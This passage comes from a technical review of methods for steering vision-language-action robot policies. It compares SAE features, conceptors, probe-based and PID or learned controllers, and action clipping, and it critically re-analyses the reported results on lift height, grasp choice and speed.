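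According to Jin and colleagues, Swann's group first selected features using statistics of their activity and then labelled them by hand, comparing the activity with video of the rollout. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which compares VLAs with models that also predict future images, adopts four of these statistics:

- the share of episodes in which a feature becomes active
- how often it switches on
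- how long it stays on relative to the episode
- how strong its activity is

A feature for closing the gripper should appear in most episodes and switch on briefly. A feature that is active throughout a single demonstration is more likely to be memorised. A classifier trained on features people have already checked can then sort the rest. *Beyond Task Success* does this with three more statistics.

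Such a classifier reduces the labelling work but can repeat the labellers' mistakes. A feature for an unusual but general skill, such as turning a knob, would appear in few episodes and could be mistaken for a memorised one.

Swann and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small dataset increases memorisation. Larger datasets favoured general features, as did knowledge insulation, a training technique that keeps the action expert's learning signal from altering the vision-language part. In Häon and colleagues' UR5 trials, fine-tuning used at most 120 demonstrations per task, so directions from such a model might work in the scene where the demonstrations were recorded but fail elsewhere.

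Swann and colleagues also steered π0.5 on a real DROID arm. According to Grant and colleagues, SAE features influenced which object the arm chose when the instruction was empty. The test is easier to interpret because no instruction competes with the feature, but it therefore does not show that the feature could override an instruction to take a different object.

### Features that change when the robot does something

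To choose features automatically, Jin and colleagues first found moments when the robot's movement changed. They reduced the gripper's path to the fewest waypoints whose connecting straight lines stay within a set distance of the original path. A rollout had about four to seven such points. They then grouped similar points within each task by camera image, robot state and progress through the rollout, and kept groups that appeared in at least half of the rollouts. The groups typically corresponded to approaching, grasping or releasing an object. This grouping used no information from the SAE, so it is an independent reference for judging the features.

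Next, they examined each feature's activity from five steps before each key moment to five steps after it. A feature scored highly if its activity peaked, switched on or switched off at that moment. They first subtracted each feature's average activity, so a constantly active feature scored zero. For comparison, they also ranked features by average activity near the key moments and by average activity over the whole task, and picked a random set of features.

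To test the rankings, Jin and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero and measured task success. The table shows averages over the top five features for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5:

| Model part and layer | No change | Changes at key moments | Active near key moments | Active throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
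| π0.5 action expert, 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, features that change at key moments had a clearly larger effect than features that are simply active, and three of them accounted for nearly all of that effect. In π0.5, ranking features by their change at key moments gave no such advantage. Removing one feature from the vision-language part had little effect, whichever ranking selected it, but removing any highly ranked feature from the action expert stopped the robot from working.

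The vision-language part is not completely robust. When Jin and colleagues removed 16 random active features together at layer 0, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 98% to 8%. Doing the same at layer 16 had almost no effect, which fits the observation that a late change can reach the action expert through only a few remaining layers.

A drop in success after removing a feature shows that the robot needs the feature, but not what the feature represents. Removing a feature selected for one task lowered success nearly as much on a different task, so many of these features probably contribute to movement in general.

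Strengthening individual features gives more specific evidence. In two bowl-lifting tasks, Jin and colleagues scaled three ranked and three random features at layer 5 of the action expert. One feature in each task consistently raised the bowl. Multiplying its activity by 1.5 increased the average lift by 6.1 cm in one task and 7.2 cm in the other, and all 50 rollouts succeeded. One of the two features came from the random set, so ranking by key moments is not yet a dependable way to find features that control height. They also selected both features after seeing their effects, so tests in new scenes are needed to show how much of the increase remains.

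The strength α is hard to set because success drops sharply over a narrow range of values as a feature is suppressed. The group therefore limited the scaling on the real ALOHA arm to avoid sudden large movements. Suppressing features at layer 17 moved the arm farther from the chips named in the prompt, and earlier layers gave noisier results. Suppression disrupted the arm's response to the instruction but did not let the experimenters choose the colour.

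According to Jin and colleagues, Khan and colleagues (2025) instead derived SAE directions from pairs of inputs that differ in the target action. The SAE was trained on text, and in simulation its directions steered the gripper of Magma, another VLA. Such pairs are a weak kind of label, so this approach falls between SAE features and probes.

### Keeping the directions that successful runs use

Contrastive conceptor activation steering (COAST; Miao and colleagues, 2026) requires only a record of which rollouts succeeded. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of vectors has large components and weakens the others. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors for recurrent neural networks in 2014, and Postmus and Abreu applied them to language models ten years later.

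To build one, record hidden states h and compute R, the average of hhᵀ. The conceptor C minimises the average of ‖h − Ch‖² plus a penalty of α⁻²‖C‖², where ‖C‖² is the sum of its squared entries. (This α sets how selective C is and has nothing to do with the steering constants above.) The solution is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

C multiplies the component of a hidden state along each direction by λ/(λ + α⁻²), where λ is the mean square of the hidden states along that direction. If α is 1, C keeps 90% of the component where λ = 9 and only 9% where λ = 0.1. Steering replaces h with Ch, or with a mixture of h and Ch for a weaker effect.

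A conceptor built from successful rollouts alone would mostly keep what all rollouts have in common, since failed attempts also involve reaching and grasping. Conceptor algebra can remove the shared part. The matrix I − C keeps what C suppresses, and for two conceptors A and B, the matrix (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹ keeps only what both keep. Suppose the conceptor S for successful rollouts keeps 90% of each of two directions, while the conceptor F for failed rollouts keeps 90% of the first and 10% of the second. Combining S with I − F keeps about 10% of the first direction, which success and failure share, and about 82% of the second, which distinguishes success.

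Grant and colleagues describe COAST as gating one layer towards a subspace of successful rollouts. They report that it raised success on the commanded task in π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5, an open humanoid-robot model. They also report that Miao and colleagues used a DROID arm as well. COAST is meant to make the robot do the same task more reliably, rather than to change its lift height or speed.

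Higher success is useful even if nobody knows what the subspace represents, but not knowing makes the method harder to diagnose. Failed rollouts often run until the time limit, so they contain many hidden states recorded after the arm has stalled. The contrast may then capture whether the arm has stalled more than whether it is grasping correctly. Comparing successful and failed rollouts over the same early steps would reduce this problem.

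### What each method costs

| Method | Data needed to find directions | Feature chosen in advance? | Main test | Known side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | None beyond the weights and vocabulary | Yes, as a word | Behaviour compared with random vectors and changed prompts | Clusters can mix opposites or related ideas |
| SAE features | Recorded hidden states, often tens of rollouts per task | Usually no | Removing or scaling features during rollouts | Small changes in strength can stop the robot working |
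| Conceptors | Recorded hidden states and the outcome of each rollout | No, only success | Task success | May weaken unusual but useful behaviour |

Conceptors have the listed side effect because they suppress whatever rarely appears in successful recordings, including movements that a new scene might require.

Value vectors are the easiest to try, and a user can start with the word for the behaviour they want. They are a poor choice for behaviour without a simple name, such as picking up a mug without getting the gripper in the coffee. SAEs can reveal features that nobody thought to look for, but someone then has to work out what each one does.

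That work offsets much of the effort saved by not labelling examples. In Jin and colleagues' OpenVLA experiments, about 2,600 of the layer-31 features (8%) were active. Testing each at one strength, with five rollouts on each of ten tasks, would take about 130,000 rollouts for a single LIBERO suite. At one minute per rollout, a real arm would need to run continuously for about three months. Ranking the features reduces the number of tests but can discard useful features, as the randomly chosen height feature shows.

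For a feature that robots already record, such as gripper height, a probe is usually more practical. Its output is in centimetres, so a user can specify a target range, whereas an SAE feature or a value-vector constant has no physical units. A researcher who finds a promising direction without labels can still fit a scale afterwards by measuring the behaviour at several steering strengths.

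## Closed-loop trials on lift height, grasp and object choice

Buurmeijer and colleagues ran their controller on π0.5 in closed loop, with the model's weights frozen, to test whether the robot does what the user wants over a whole task. An accurate probe and a push that changes the commanded action don't guarantee this. They limited how high the robot lifts a bowl, and tried to change how it grasps an object and which of two objects it takes. The trials used the LIBERO simulator and a real DROID robot. According to *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, the DROID platform has a Franka Panda arm with a Robotiq gripper, one camera behind the arm and another on the wrist.

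### Predicting an outcome before it happens

A robot can record its gripper's height at every frame, but its choice of grasp is only clear once the hand closes. To train a probe to predict that choice, researchers run the unsteered policy, save its hidden states, and label each rollout after it ends. The label yᵢ is 1 if rollout i ended with the hand on the mug's handle and 0 otherwise. They pair every hidden state xᵢₜ from before the grasp with yᵢ, then fit the probe as they would for any yes-or-no feature.

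As long as the images look the same whichever grasp will follow, the probe minimises its loss by predicting the overall share of handle grasps. Frames from after the grasp would train it to detect a hand already on the handle, which doesn't help steer the hand there.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, faced a similar problem when steering π0.5 towards successful rollouts. They labelled a failed rollout's time steps as failures only from the moment the gripper left the region that successful rollouts passed through.

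Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their probes to the same 50 unsteered rollouts that provided the baseline rates. In the mug task, the robot took the handle in 14% of these rollouts, so the probe had only seven handle grasps to learn from. Recording many frames per rollout doesn't help much, because neighbouring frames look alike and share a label. If each rollout contributed 40 frames, a probe with about 2,000 weights could fit nearly all of the labels without being able to predict labels in new rollouts, so the real test of the probe is how the steered rollouts turn out.

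Using the 50 rollouts twice does not inflate the controller's results, since the steered rollouts are new, but it required all the unsteered rollouts to come first. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that the usual statistics require unchanged conditions, and give the example of light changing as the sun sets. Alternating the steered rollouts with a second set of unsteered ones would have ruled out drift in conditions. Drift is unlikely to explain a rise of 60 percentage points, but it could matter for small differences.

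### Lift limits in simulation

In LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot moves a black bowl to a plate, Buurmeijer and colleagues imposed either a ceiling of 0.10 m or a floor of 0.20 m on the lift height. They ran 100 rollouts per method and report that the controller improved constraint satisfaction without reducing task performance.

They compared the controller with four other methods:

- Prompting adds the wish to the instruction.
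- Value vectors set a few neurons related to a word such as "low" to a constant, as Häon and colleagues did.
- Rejection sampling draws several action chunks and executes one that satisfies the limit.
- Action clipping lets the model compute its action as usual, then changes any command that would break the limit.

Prompting is the easiest method to try, but the wording of an instruction often has little effect on what a robot policy does. Grant and colleagues found that the visual pathway dominated action generation in all six models they studied. Ordinary demonstrations also do little to teach a policy to connect words such as "low" with lift height.

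Value vectors satisfied the ceiling in about 74% of rollouts and the floor in none. Zero successes in 100 rollouts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, so the method was practically useless for making the robot lift higher. Häon and colleagues saw the same asymmetry on their UR5 arm. A ceiling is also easier to satisfy by accident than a floor, which requires the robot to lift the bowl.

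Rejection sampling succeeded less than 10% of the time, even with 100 candidates per decision and 583% more inference time. The candidates come from the same images and instruction and differ only in their starting noise. If each had a 1% chance of producing an acceptable lift, at least one of 100 would do so 63% of the time. A success rate below 10% implies a chance of about 0.1% or less per candidate, assuming that one draw decides the lift. In practice, several chunks in a row have to be suitable, which makes success rarer. The policy probably lifts the bowl to much the same height whatever the noise, so drawing more samples mostly repeats the same lift.

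*RL²-VLA* (2026) supports this explanation. In its tests on π0, drawing more action samples reduced the error of the best one, but when the policy was failing, the error fell most with methods that made the samples more diverse. The tests assumed a perfect judge to pick the best sample.

Sampling can work well when the policy already does the right thing some of the time. Lei and colleagues chose 15 simulated tasks on which π0.5 succeeded in roughly 10–85% of rollouts. Drawing 16 candidates and executing the one that a classifier scored highest raised the average success rate from 44.4% to 58.6%, while steering the hidden state raised it to 66.2%. Sampling took 1,075 milliseconds per inference, compared with 136 for steering, but it did better on seven of the 15 tasks. Its poor result on lift height therefore has more to do with limits outside the policy's usual behavior than with sampling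 in general.

Action clipping did well on the lift limits, unsurprisingly, since software can calculate the gripper's height from the joint angles and its next movement from the command. With a 10 cm ceiling, if the gripper is at 9 cm and the model commands a rise of 2 cm, the software shortens the rise to 1 cm. A 20 cm floor is harder to enforce because the gripper has to go below it to pick up the bowl and put it down, so the software must detect when the lift is under way. Neither rule needs a probe, labelled rollouts or access to the model's hidden states.

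The first version of the paper, from March 2026, described different limits on the same simulated tasks. When set to keep the gripper above or below its starting height for the first 15 steps, the controller did so almost perfectly, with a modest drop in task success. It could also hold the gripper open or closed while more than 90% of rollouts succeeded. Over the first 25 steps, it slowed the robot reliably but was less accurate at speeding it up, which Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest is because the training data contained few fast movements. The data may also have contained few high lifts, which would help to explain why the value vectors failed to enforce the floor.

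### When to change the action instead of the hidden state

The lift trials show that steering hidden states works, but they are weak evidence for its practical value because clipping, a much simpler method, works too. Clipping is usually the better choice for a quantity that software can compute from the command and the robot's own sensors, such as height, speed or distance from the edge of the workspace. It acts directly on the movement, so its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the model uses a feature in the way a probe reads it.

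More advanced filters apply the same idea to obstacles. AEGIS, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *VLSA*, finds the closest action u to the model's action u₀ that keeps the gripper away from an obstacle. It minimises ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where h is the distance to the obstacle and α(h) is 10h. The gripper can approach quickly from far away, but it must slow down as it gets close and stop approaching when h reaches zero. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller solves the same kind of problem, but it makes the smallest change to the hidden state instead of the action.

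On a version of LIBERO with added obstacles, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes for π0.5 from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. In theory, it prevents every gripper collision. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception, which relies on a separate vision-language model to name the most dangerous obstacle and on a detector and depth cameras to locate it. Sometimes the filter avoided the obstacle but pushed the arm into positions rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones, and the policy then failed to finish the task. Clipping a lift carries the same risk, because the model may keep commanding a rise that the software keeps cancelling.

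Some methods fall between the two approaches. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reads one attention layer from the forward pass that π0.5 already makes, but corrects the resulting action. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) enforces the constraint while the model turns noise into an action chunk, so it can shape the whole planned movement. It reports 82.81% collision avoidance and 81.62% task success, better than a filter that corrects one action at a time.

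None of these methods offers a simple rule for taking a mug by the handle, because no single command produces a handle grasp, and the same movement to the left may bring the hand closer to the handle in one scene and farther from it in another. A filter would have to locate the handle and plan a path to it, which is most of the policy's job. A hidden-state intervention can leave the planning to the policy and change only which of its usual grasps it carries out. The grasp and object trials are therefore the main support for steering hidden states.

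### Grasp and object choice

In the grasp trials, the robot had to take a wine bottle with the preferred grasp, or a mug by the handle. In the object trials, it had to choose a banana over a fork, or glass over plastic for an oven. Buurmeijer and colleagues report the following rates, and the oven task also has value vectors as a baseline. The 95% intervals are calculated here from the rates, assuming 50 independent rollouts per row.

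| Wanted behaviour | Method | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred grasp of the wine bottle | Unsteered | 28% | 17–42% |
| Preferred grasp of the wine bottle | Controller | 73% | 59–83% |
| Mug by the handle | Unsteered | 14% | 7–26% |
| Mug by the handle | Controller | 74% | 60–84% |
| Banana over fork | Unsteered | 52% | 39–65% |
| Banana over fork | Controller | 100% | 93–100% |
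| Glass over plastic | Unsteered | 48% | 35–61% |
| Glass over plastic | Value vectors | 94% | 84–98% |
| Glass over plastic | Controller | 100% | 93–100% |

The 73% for the wine bottle cannot come from exactly 50 rollouts, because 36 out of 50 would be 72% and 37 would be 74%. If it came from 100 rollouts, the interval would be 64–81%, which would not change the conclusion.

These are Wilson intervals, which *Physical AI* (2026) recommends, along with the Clopper–Pearson method, for rates near 0 or 1. For an observed rate p in n rollouts, with z = 1.96, the two ends are

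[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

When every rollout succeeds, p is 1 and the lower end of the interval simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 50 rollouts, this is 50/53.84, or about 93%. A controller that picks the wrong object 7 times in 100 could still get a perfect score in a trial of this size, and that uncertainty matters for a robot that puts things in an oven every day.

The improvement over the unsteered policy is clear in all four tasks. The intervals are far apart, and chance would produce differences this large less than once in 10,000 trials. The grasp results are arguably more impressive than the object-choice results, despite lower final rates, because the controller had to overcome a strong tendency not to grasp the mug by its handle. In object choice, the unsteered robot already took the preferred object about half the time. The controller still failed to get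 a handle grasp in about a quarter of rollouts, which is a high failure rate when another grasp may put a gripper finger in the drink.

The comparison with value vectors in the oven task is much less clear. The controller chose correctly in 50 of 50 rollouts and the value vectors in 47. If the methods were equally good, the probability that three errors among 100 rollouts would all fall in the value-vector group is C(50,3)/C(100,3) = 19,600/161,700, or 0.12. Including the opposite split gives a p-value of 0.24 under Fisher's exact test, so three errors are not enough to show that the controller is better. The value vectors would have needed at least six errors for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

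This doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, either. Sets of 50 trials can reveal a difference as large as 14% versus 74%, but not small differences between two methods that both work. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent rollouts per policy, at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

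Even a significant difference would not have shown which part of the controller made it better, because the controller and the value vectors differ in both the direction of the push and how they set its strength. *ObserverBench* (2026) makes the general point that changing an estimate and an intervention direction together tests only the combined system. A constant push along the probe's direction would isolate the benefit of adjusting the strength. Pushes of the same size in a random direction would show how much the probe's direction matters. Lei and colleagues ran a random-direction control in their own study, and success was 44.0%, practically the same as without steering.

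The two perfect scores also need a qualification, because a rollout in the object trials counted as a success if the robot handled the preferred object, even if it did not finish the task. A robot that picked up the glass and dropped it on the way to the oven would have met this criterion. The robot could have completed the task in fewer than 100% of rollouts, and a steering vector that improves the choice of object might still make the rest of the movement worse. A stricter score would count only rollouts in which the robot chooses the right object and completes the task.

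### What the trials varied

The lift trials used the scenes of LIBERO-Spatial, where only the bowls' positions vary between tasks. They therefore tested the limits on one kind of object in a familiar setting, from different starting positions. They did not include other objects or show whether a probe fitted on this suite could limit lifts in a different kitchen.

The other trials covered two kinds of grasp and two pairs of objects, and each probe was fitted to unsteered rollouts of the same task it was later used on. They show that 50 rollouts can be enough to fit a probe that changes behaviour in a known task, but not that a handle probe fitted to one mug would work on a differently shaped mug, or that a probe for choosing glass would work among five containers. The controller may also have steered the arm towards a location rather than a kind of object.

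Lei and colleagues found that a steering direction learned in one scene can raise or lower success in another. A direction learned for putting a bowl on a plate with a changed background raised success from 62% to 86% when the objects had been moved instead. In a task with a can of alphabet soup, a direction learned with moved objects lowered success from about 59% to 46% when the background had changed instead. The robot grasped the bowl inaccurately in both bowl scenes, but it confused the can with butter in one soup scene and with salad dressing in the other. A direction may therefore transfer only when the robot makes the same kind of mistake in both scenes.

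The first version of Buurmeijer and colleagues' paper gives a related condition for closed-loop use: the robot's own movements must not lead to inputs unlike those used to fit the probe. Successful steering makes this condition harder to meet. Only 7 of the 50 mug rollouts used for fitting ended in a handle grasp, but once the controller works, most rollouts enter the part of the approach that only those seven covered. The high rate of handle grasps with steering suggests that the probe remained useful there, at least for this mug.

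### Limits that Buurmeijer and colleagues acknowledge

The method needs labels, which large robot datasets do not always contain. For grasps and object choices, someone may have to watch every rollout to label it. Labelling fifty short videos is manageable for one preference, but each new preference needs its own probe. If the unsteered robot never performs the desired behaviour, the probe has no positive examples to learn from.

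Buurmeijer and colleagues also changed only the vision-language part of π0.5, not the action expert. Lei and colleagues have since steered the action expert directly. They added a vector to one action token per layer in the last of the ten steps that turn noise into movement, which produced the rise from 44.4% to 66.2%. On a real arm, the same method raised the success rate from 24% to 44% at removing a memory module from a motherboard and from 12% to 32% at pulling out a USB connector, with 50 trials per condition. They criticise earlier steering studies, including Buurmeijer and colleagues', for testing a small set of chosen behaviours instead of general task performance. The two approaches serve different purposes, since a user may want a robot to hold a mug differently even when it already succeeds at the task.

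The controller offers no safety guarantee. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that safety-critical uses would require proven bounds on an intervention's effects. Until such bounds exist, a robot that must never lift above 10 cm needs a limit on its commands, even if a controller is steering the model's hidden states.

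## Adjusting the strength of an intervention as the robot moves

Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller recalculates the intervention at every forward pass, using only the probe's output. If the arm doesn't follow its command, the controller can respond only when the model's next inputs, such as camera images or joint readings, change that output. A controller can instead measure a physical quantity after each movement, such as the gripper's height or speed, and use its difference from the target to set the strength of the next intervention.

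A controller that uses measurements to adjust the intervention's strength does not need an accurate probe, but the intervention must move the measured quantity in a known direction. If a stronger intervention lowers the arm when it should raise it, the error grows, the controller strengthens the intervention further, and the arm sinks lower.

### Can one forward pass control speed?

In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues present CTRL-STEER, which uses measured errors to steer OpenVLA. They argue that this feedback is especially needed to control speed and smoothness. Unlike height, speed depends on how the position changes over time, and OpenVLA computes each action from the current image alone. They conclude that a single forward pass cannot compute speed or smoothness, so a neuron that correlates with speed may not control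 it.

This claim is too strong for speed, because OpenVLA outputs a displacement, and dividing that by the time between commands gives a speed. At five commands a second, a commanded movement of 3 cm is a commanded speed of 15 cm/s. A forward pass therefore sets the intended speed, even if it has no information about how fast the arm was moving before.

The argument is even weaker for models that output action chunks. A π0 chunk contains 50 successive actions, so it specifies both the planned speed and how smoothly the arm should move within the chunk. Buurmeijer and colleagues label each chunk with its average commanded displacement, which is proportional to its average velocity. This label doesn't measure smoothness, because a jerky chunk and a smooth one can have the same average. A probe for smoothness could be fitted to the differences between successive actions. The first version of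 their paper also reported that the controller slowed the robot reliably without measuring its speed.

A single forward pass cannot detect whether the arm carried out the plan or guarantee smooth transitions between chunks of actions. Measured feedback helps with both, but a model that outputs actions in chunks can use it only the next time it runs.

### A PID controller for steering strength

CTRL-STEER overwrites the activations of ten neurons. Babu and colleagues chose the neurons by which words each one promotes, much as Häon and colleagues did. The method uses a coefficient αₜ that changes at every step rather than a constant one. The error is eₜ = c* − cₜ, where cₜ is the measured height or speed and c* is the target. The target height is twice the gripper's starting height, and the target speed is 30 cm/s. Both exceed anything the unsteered robot reached in LIBERO.

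A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard tool in engineering, turns the error into a coefficient:

αₜ = K_P eₜ + K_I (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ) + K_D (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The proportional term responds only to the current error, so by itself it usually stops short of the target. If holding the arm at the target takes a coefficient of 3 and K_P = 4, the proportional term supplies 3 only when the error is 0.75, so the arm settles that far below the target. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes the same problem in language models, with layers in place of time steps, and shows that several common steering methods amount to proportional control and share this leftover error.

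The integral term removes the leftover error by adding up past errors, so the push keeps growing until the arm reaches the target. The derivative term strengthens the push when the error is growing and weakens it when the error is shrinking, which reduces overshoot.

Babu and colleagues use gains of K_P = 4.0, K_I = 0.5 and K_D = 1.0. As an example, suppose the gripper starts at 1.00 m, so the target is 2.00 m, and it rises 5 cm per step. With the errors in metres, the first three steps are:

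| Step | Height | Error | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 1.05 m | 0.95 | 3.80 | 0.98 | −0.05 | 4.73 |
| 2 | 1.10 m | 0.90 | 3.60 | 1.43 | −0.05 | 4.98 |

The coefficient rises even though the arm is getting closer to the target, because the integral term grows faster than the proportional term shrinks. If the arm then stayed at 1.10 m, the coefficient would pass 20 at step 36. CTRL-STEER clips the coefficient to between 0 and 20 because stronger interventions harmed task performance. Because the lower limit is 0, the controller can switch the neurons off when the arm is too high but cannot reverse the push.

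The implementation probably limits the sum of errors in the published formula, perhaps through the "control horizon of 20 steps" that the paper lists among its settings. Because the height target is out of reach, the error never changes sign, and without a limit the sum can only grow. The coefficient should then reach 20 early in a rollout and stay there, making the controller nearly the same as a fixed coefficient of 20. The results rule this out, because on LIBERO-Goal the policy succeeded in 79% of rollouts with the PID controller and in 41% with a fixed 20. If the sum included only the last 20 errors, the coefficient in the example would level off at 12.6.

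The coefficient for speed also depends on whether the error is measured in centimetres or metres. An arm moving at 14 cm/s is 16 cm/s too slow. In centimetres, the proportional term alone would be 64, so the controller would always be at its limit. In metres, with the same 20-step sum, the coefficient would settle at about 2.2, less than half the weakest fixed value Babu and colleagues tested. The high success rates they report for speed steering are more consistent with an error measured in metres.

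### A learned controller

The PID controller applies one coefficient to all ten neurons. Babu and colleagues searched for neurons related to "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", so the coefficient may strengthen opposing directions at once. The controller also reacts only to past errors and cannot account for whether the task will succeed.

They therefore trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, which sets a separate coefficient for each neuron. At each step, the controller receives three numbers per neuron (its current activation, the change in that activation and its previous coefficient) and the fraction of the episode that has passed, for a total of 31 numbers with ten neurons.

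The learned controller does not receive the measured height or speed as an input. That measurement is used in the training reward, so after training the controller can respond to a physical error only if the error shows up in the ten activations. It therefore relies less directly on measured feedback than the PID version does.

The reward at each step is r = r_steer + λ r_task, where r_steer is the current height or speed and r_task rewards task completion. For height, Babu and colleagues tried values of λ from 100 to 1,000. These large values make sense because a gripper about a metre up gets a height reward of about 1 at every step, and a rollout can last 900 steps. If λ were too small, hovering could yield more total reward than finishing the task.

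Each task has its own controller, trained starting from the PID controller's coefficients. According to the main text, starting from random values instead lowered success from 75% to 65% and weakened the steering. But in the detailed results for the four suites, average success fell less, from 76.1% to 71.0%, and the steering measure was slightly higher without the PID start.

*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a learned controller more direct information. The controller steers a frozen policy that flies small drones around obstacles. At every step, it chooses a new scale m and offset c for each selected sparse-autoencoder feature z, and changes the feature to mz + c. The offset lets it switch on inactive features too. When the drones have to follow a set speed profile, the controller's input includes how well they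 are tracking it. Das and colleagues report success in simulation and physical tests, but their policy is much simpler than a VLA and takes no images or instructions.

### Task success on LIBERO

Babu and colleagues ran 20 rollouts of each of 40 LIBERO tasks for every method. These are the average success rates over the four suites:

| Method | Height steering | Speed steering |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 71.37% | 71.37% |
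| Fixed coefficient of 5 | 70.75% | 71.62% |
| Fixed coefficient of 10 | 71.25% | 57.87% |
| Fixed coefficient of 20 | 27.37% | 1.8% |
| PID controller | 71% | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 73.88% | 76.12% |

A fixed coefficient of 20 clearly ruins the policy. Both controllers avoid this, but so do smaller fixed coefficients of 10 for height and 5 for speed. The comparison with 20 therefore shows that this value is too large, but gives little evidence about whether the coefficient needs to vary.

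The learned controller's advantage over the unsteered policy is also uncertain. For height, it is 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with 800 rollouts per method. The reported gain for speed is larger, but it depends on a success rate of 66.5% on LIBERO-Long. The paper's own results for the ten tasks in that suite average 58.0%, the same as without steering. Using 58.0% would lower the overall success rate from 76.12% to 74.0%, and the remaining gain could also be due to chance.

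The method also has an advantage over a constant shared by a whole suite because it trains one controller per task. A fairer comparison is with the best fixed coefficient for each task, which the paper lists in its task-by-task results. For height, success with these coefficients averages 75.6%, slightly more than with the learned controller. Choosing the best coefficient after seeing the results favors the fixed method, but the controllers show no clear benefit over a constant tuned to the task.

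### How much steering remained

High success is only useful if the robot also moves higher or faster. On LIBERO, the learned controller hardly changed either:

| Suite | Height, unsteered | Height, learned | Speed, unsteered | Speed, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 83.2 cm | 80.4 cm | 11.3 cm/s | 11.0 cm/s |
| Goal | 105.6 cm | 106.2 cm | 14.0 cm/s | 14.0 cm/s |
| Object | 21.2 cm | 21.1 cm | 14.2 cm/s | 14.1 cm/s |
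| Spatial | 106.8 cm | 107.2 cm | 17.5 cm/s | 17.6 cm/s |

The gripper rose by at most 6 mm on average, although the target was double its starting height. Speed stayed far below 30 cm/s. Babu and colleagues point out that the averages include phases, such as grasping, when the robot must stay low or still. But the 95th percentile of height also rose by at most 6 mm in any suite, and their measure of how far the speed exceeds 20 cm/s changed little.

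On LIBERO-Spatial, a fixed coefficient of 10 did at least as well as the learned controller. It produced an average height of 107.3 cm and a success rate of 84%, compared with 107.2 cm and 79.5% for the controller.

Babu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which the controller reduces the steering when steering would endanger the task. Their example is putting a mug into a microwave, where the arm hits the top if it goes too high. The controllers didn't improve success on that task, where the unsteered policy, the best fixed coefficient and both controllers all succeeded in 50% of rollouts. Strong steering reduced success without adding much height. With a coefficient of 20, the average height was lower than without steering in all four suites.

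Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, found a similar problem with fixed coefficients in OpenVLA-OFT. They set 20 neurons related to "up" to a constant and measured how high the robot carried objects, giving more weight to moments when the hand was moving sideways so that hovering would not count. At a strength of 10, the carry height fell by about 7 mm on two bowl tasks, and success on eight other tasks fell from 96% to 63%. At a strength of 20, the robot never completed either bowl task. They did not test a controller with feedback, but these neurons would be a poor choice for one, because strengthening them when the arm is too low could lower it further.

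The policy can carry objects higher if its weights are changed. Tcheng and Zhu trained just 256 additional parameters by an evolutionary search and raised the carry height by 120 mm on one bowl task and 135 mm on the other, with 92% success, but success on the eight other tasks fell to 24%. With a different training method, they raised the height by an average of 65 mm, and success on the other tasks was 54%. Scaling that change down to 60% kept 32 mm of the gain and brought success on the other tasks back to 93%. Here the experimenters can choose how much success to give up for a given height, whereas on LIBERO the fixed coefficients reduce success without adding height.

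### Results on BridgeData V2 and X-VLA

CTRL-STEER's effect is clearer on pick-and-place tasks based on BridgeData V2, which Babu and colleagues ran in a simulator called SimplerEnv:

| Method | Area above threshold | Success, height steering | Average speed | Success, speed steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 39.15 | 40% | 16.93 cm/s | 40% |
| Fixed coefficient of 20 | 47.96 | 12.5% | 25.18 cm/s | 14.9% |
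| PID controller | 47.28 | 46% | 18.90 cm/s | 45.8% |
| Learned controller | 48.13 | 47.6% | 21.38 cm/s | 48.9% |

The learned controller increased speed by 26% while success rose by almost nine points. This is the best evidence that varying the coefficient can change the robot's movement without preventing it from doing the task. However, the table doesn't include weaker fixed coefficients, so a constant of 5 or 10 might have done equally well.

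The height result is harder to interpret. The "area above threshold" adds up how far the gripper is above a set height over the whole rollout, so a robot that gets stuck with its arm raised keeps increasing its score.

This probably happened with X-VLA on LIBERO-Goal. A fixed coefficient of 20 nearly quadrupled the area, from 161.58 to 626.74, but the average height fell by 2 cm and success dropped from 59% to 25%. With the learned controller, the area rose to 400.33 and success was 60%, but the average height was still slightly lower than without steering. With the PID controller, the average height rose by 5 mm and success was also 60%.

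The extra computing time is not much of an obstacle. On LIBERO-Goal, the PID controller increased the time per step by about 8% and the learned controller by about 12%.

### Optimal control across layers

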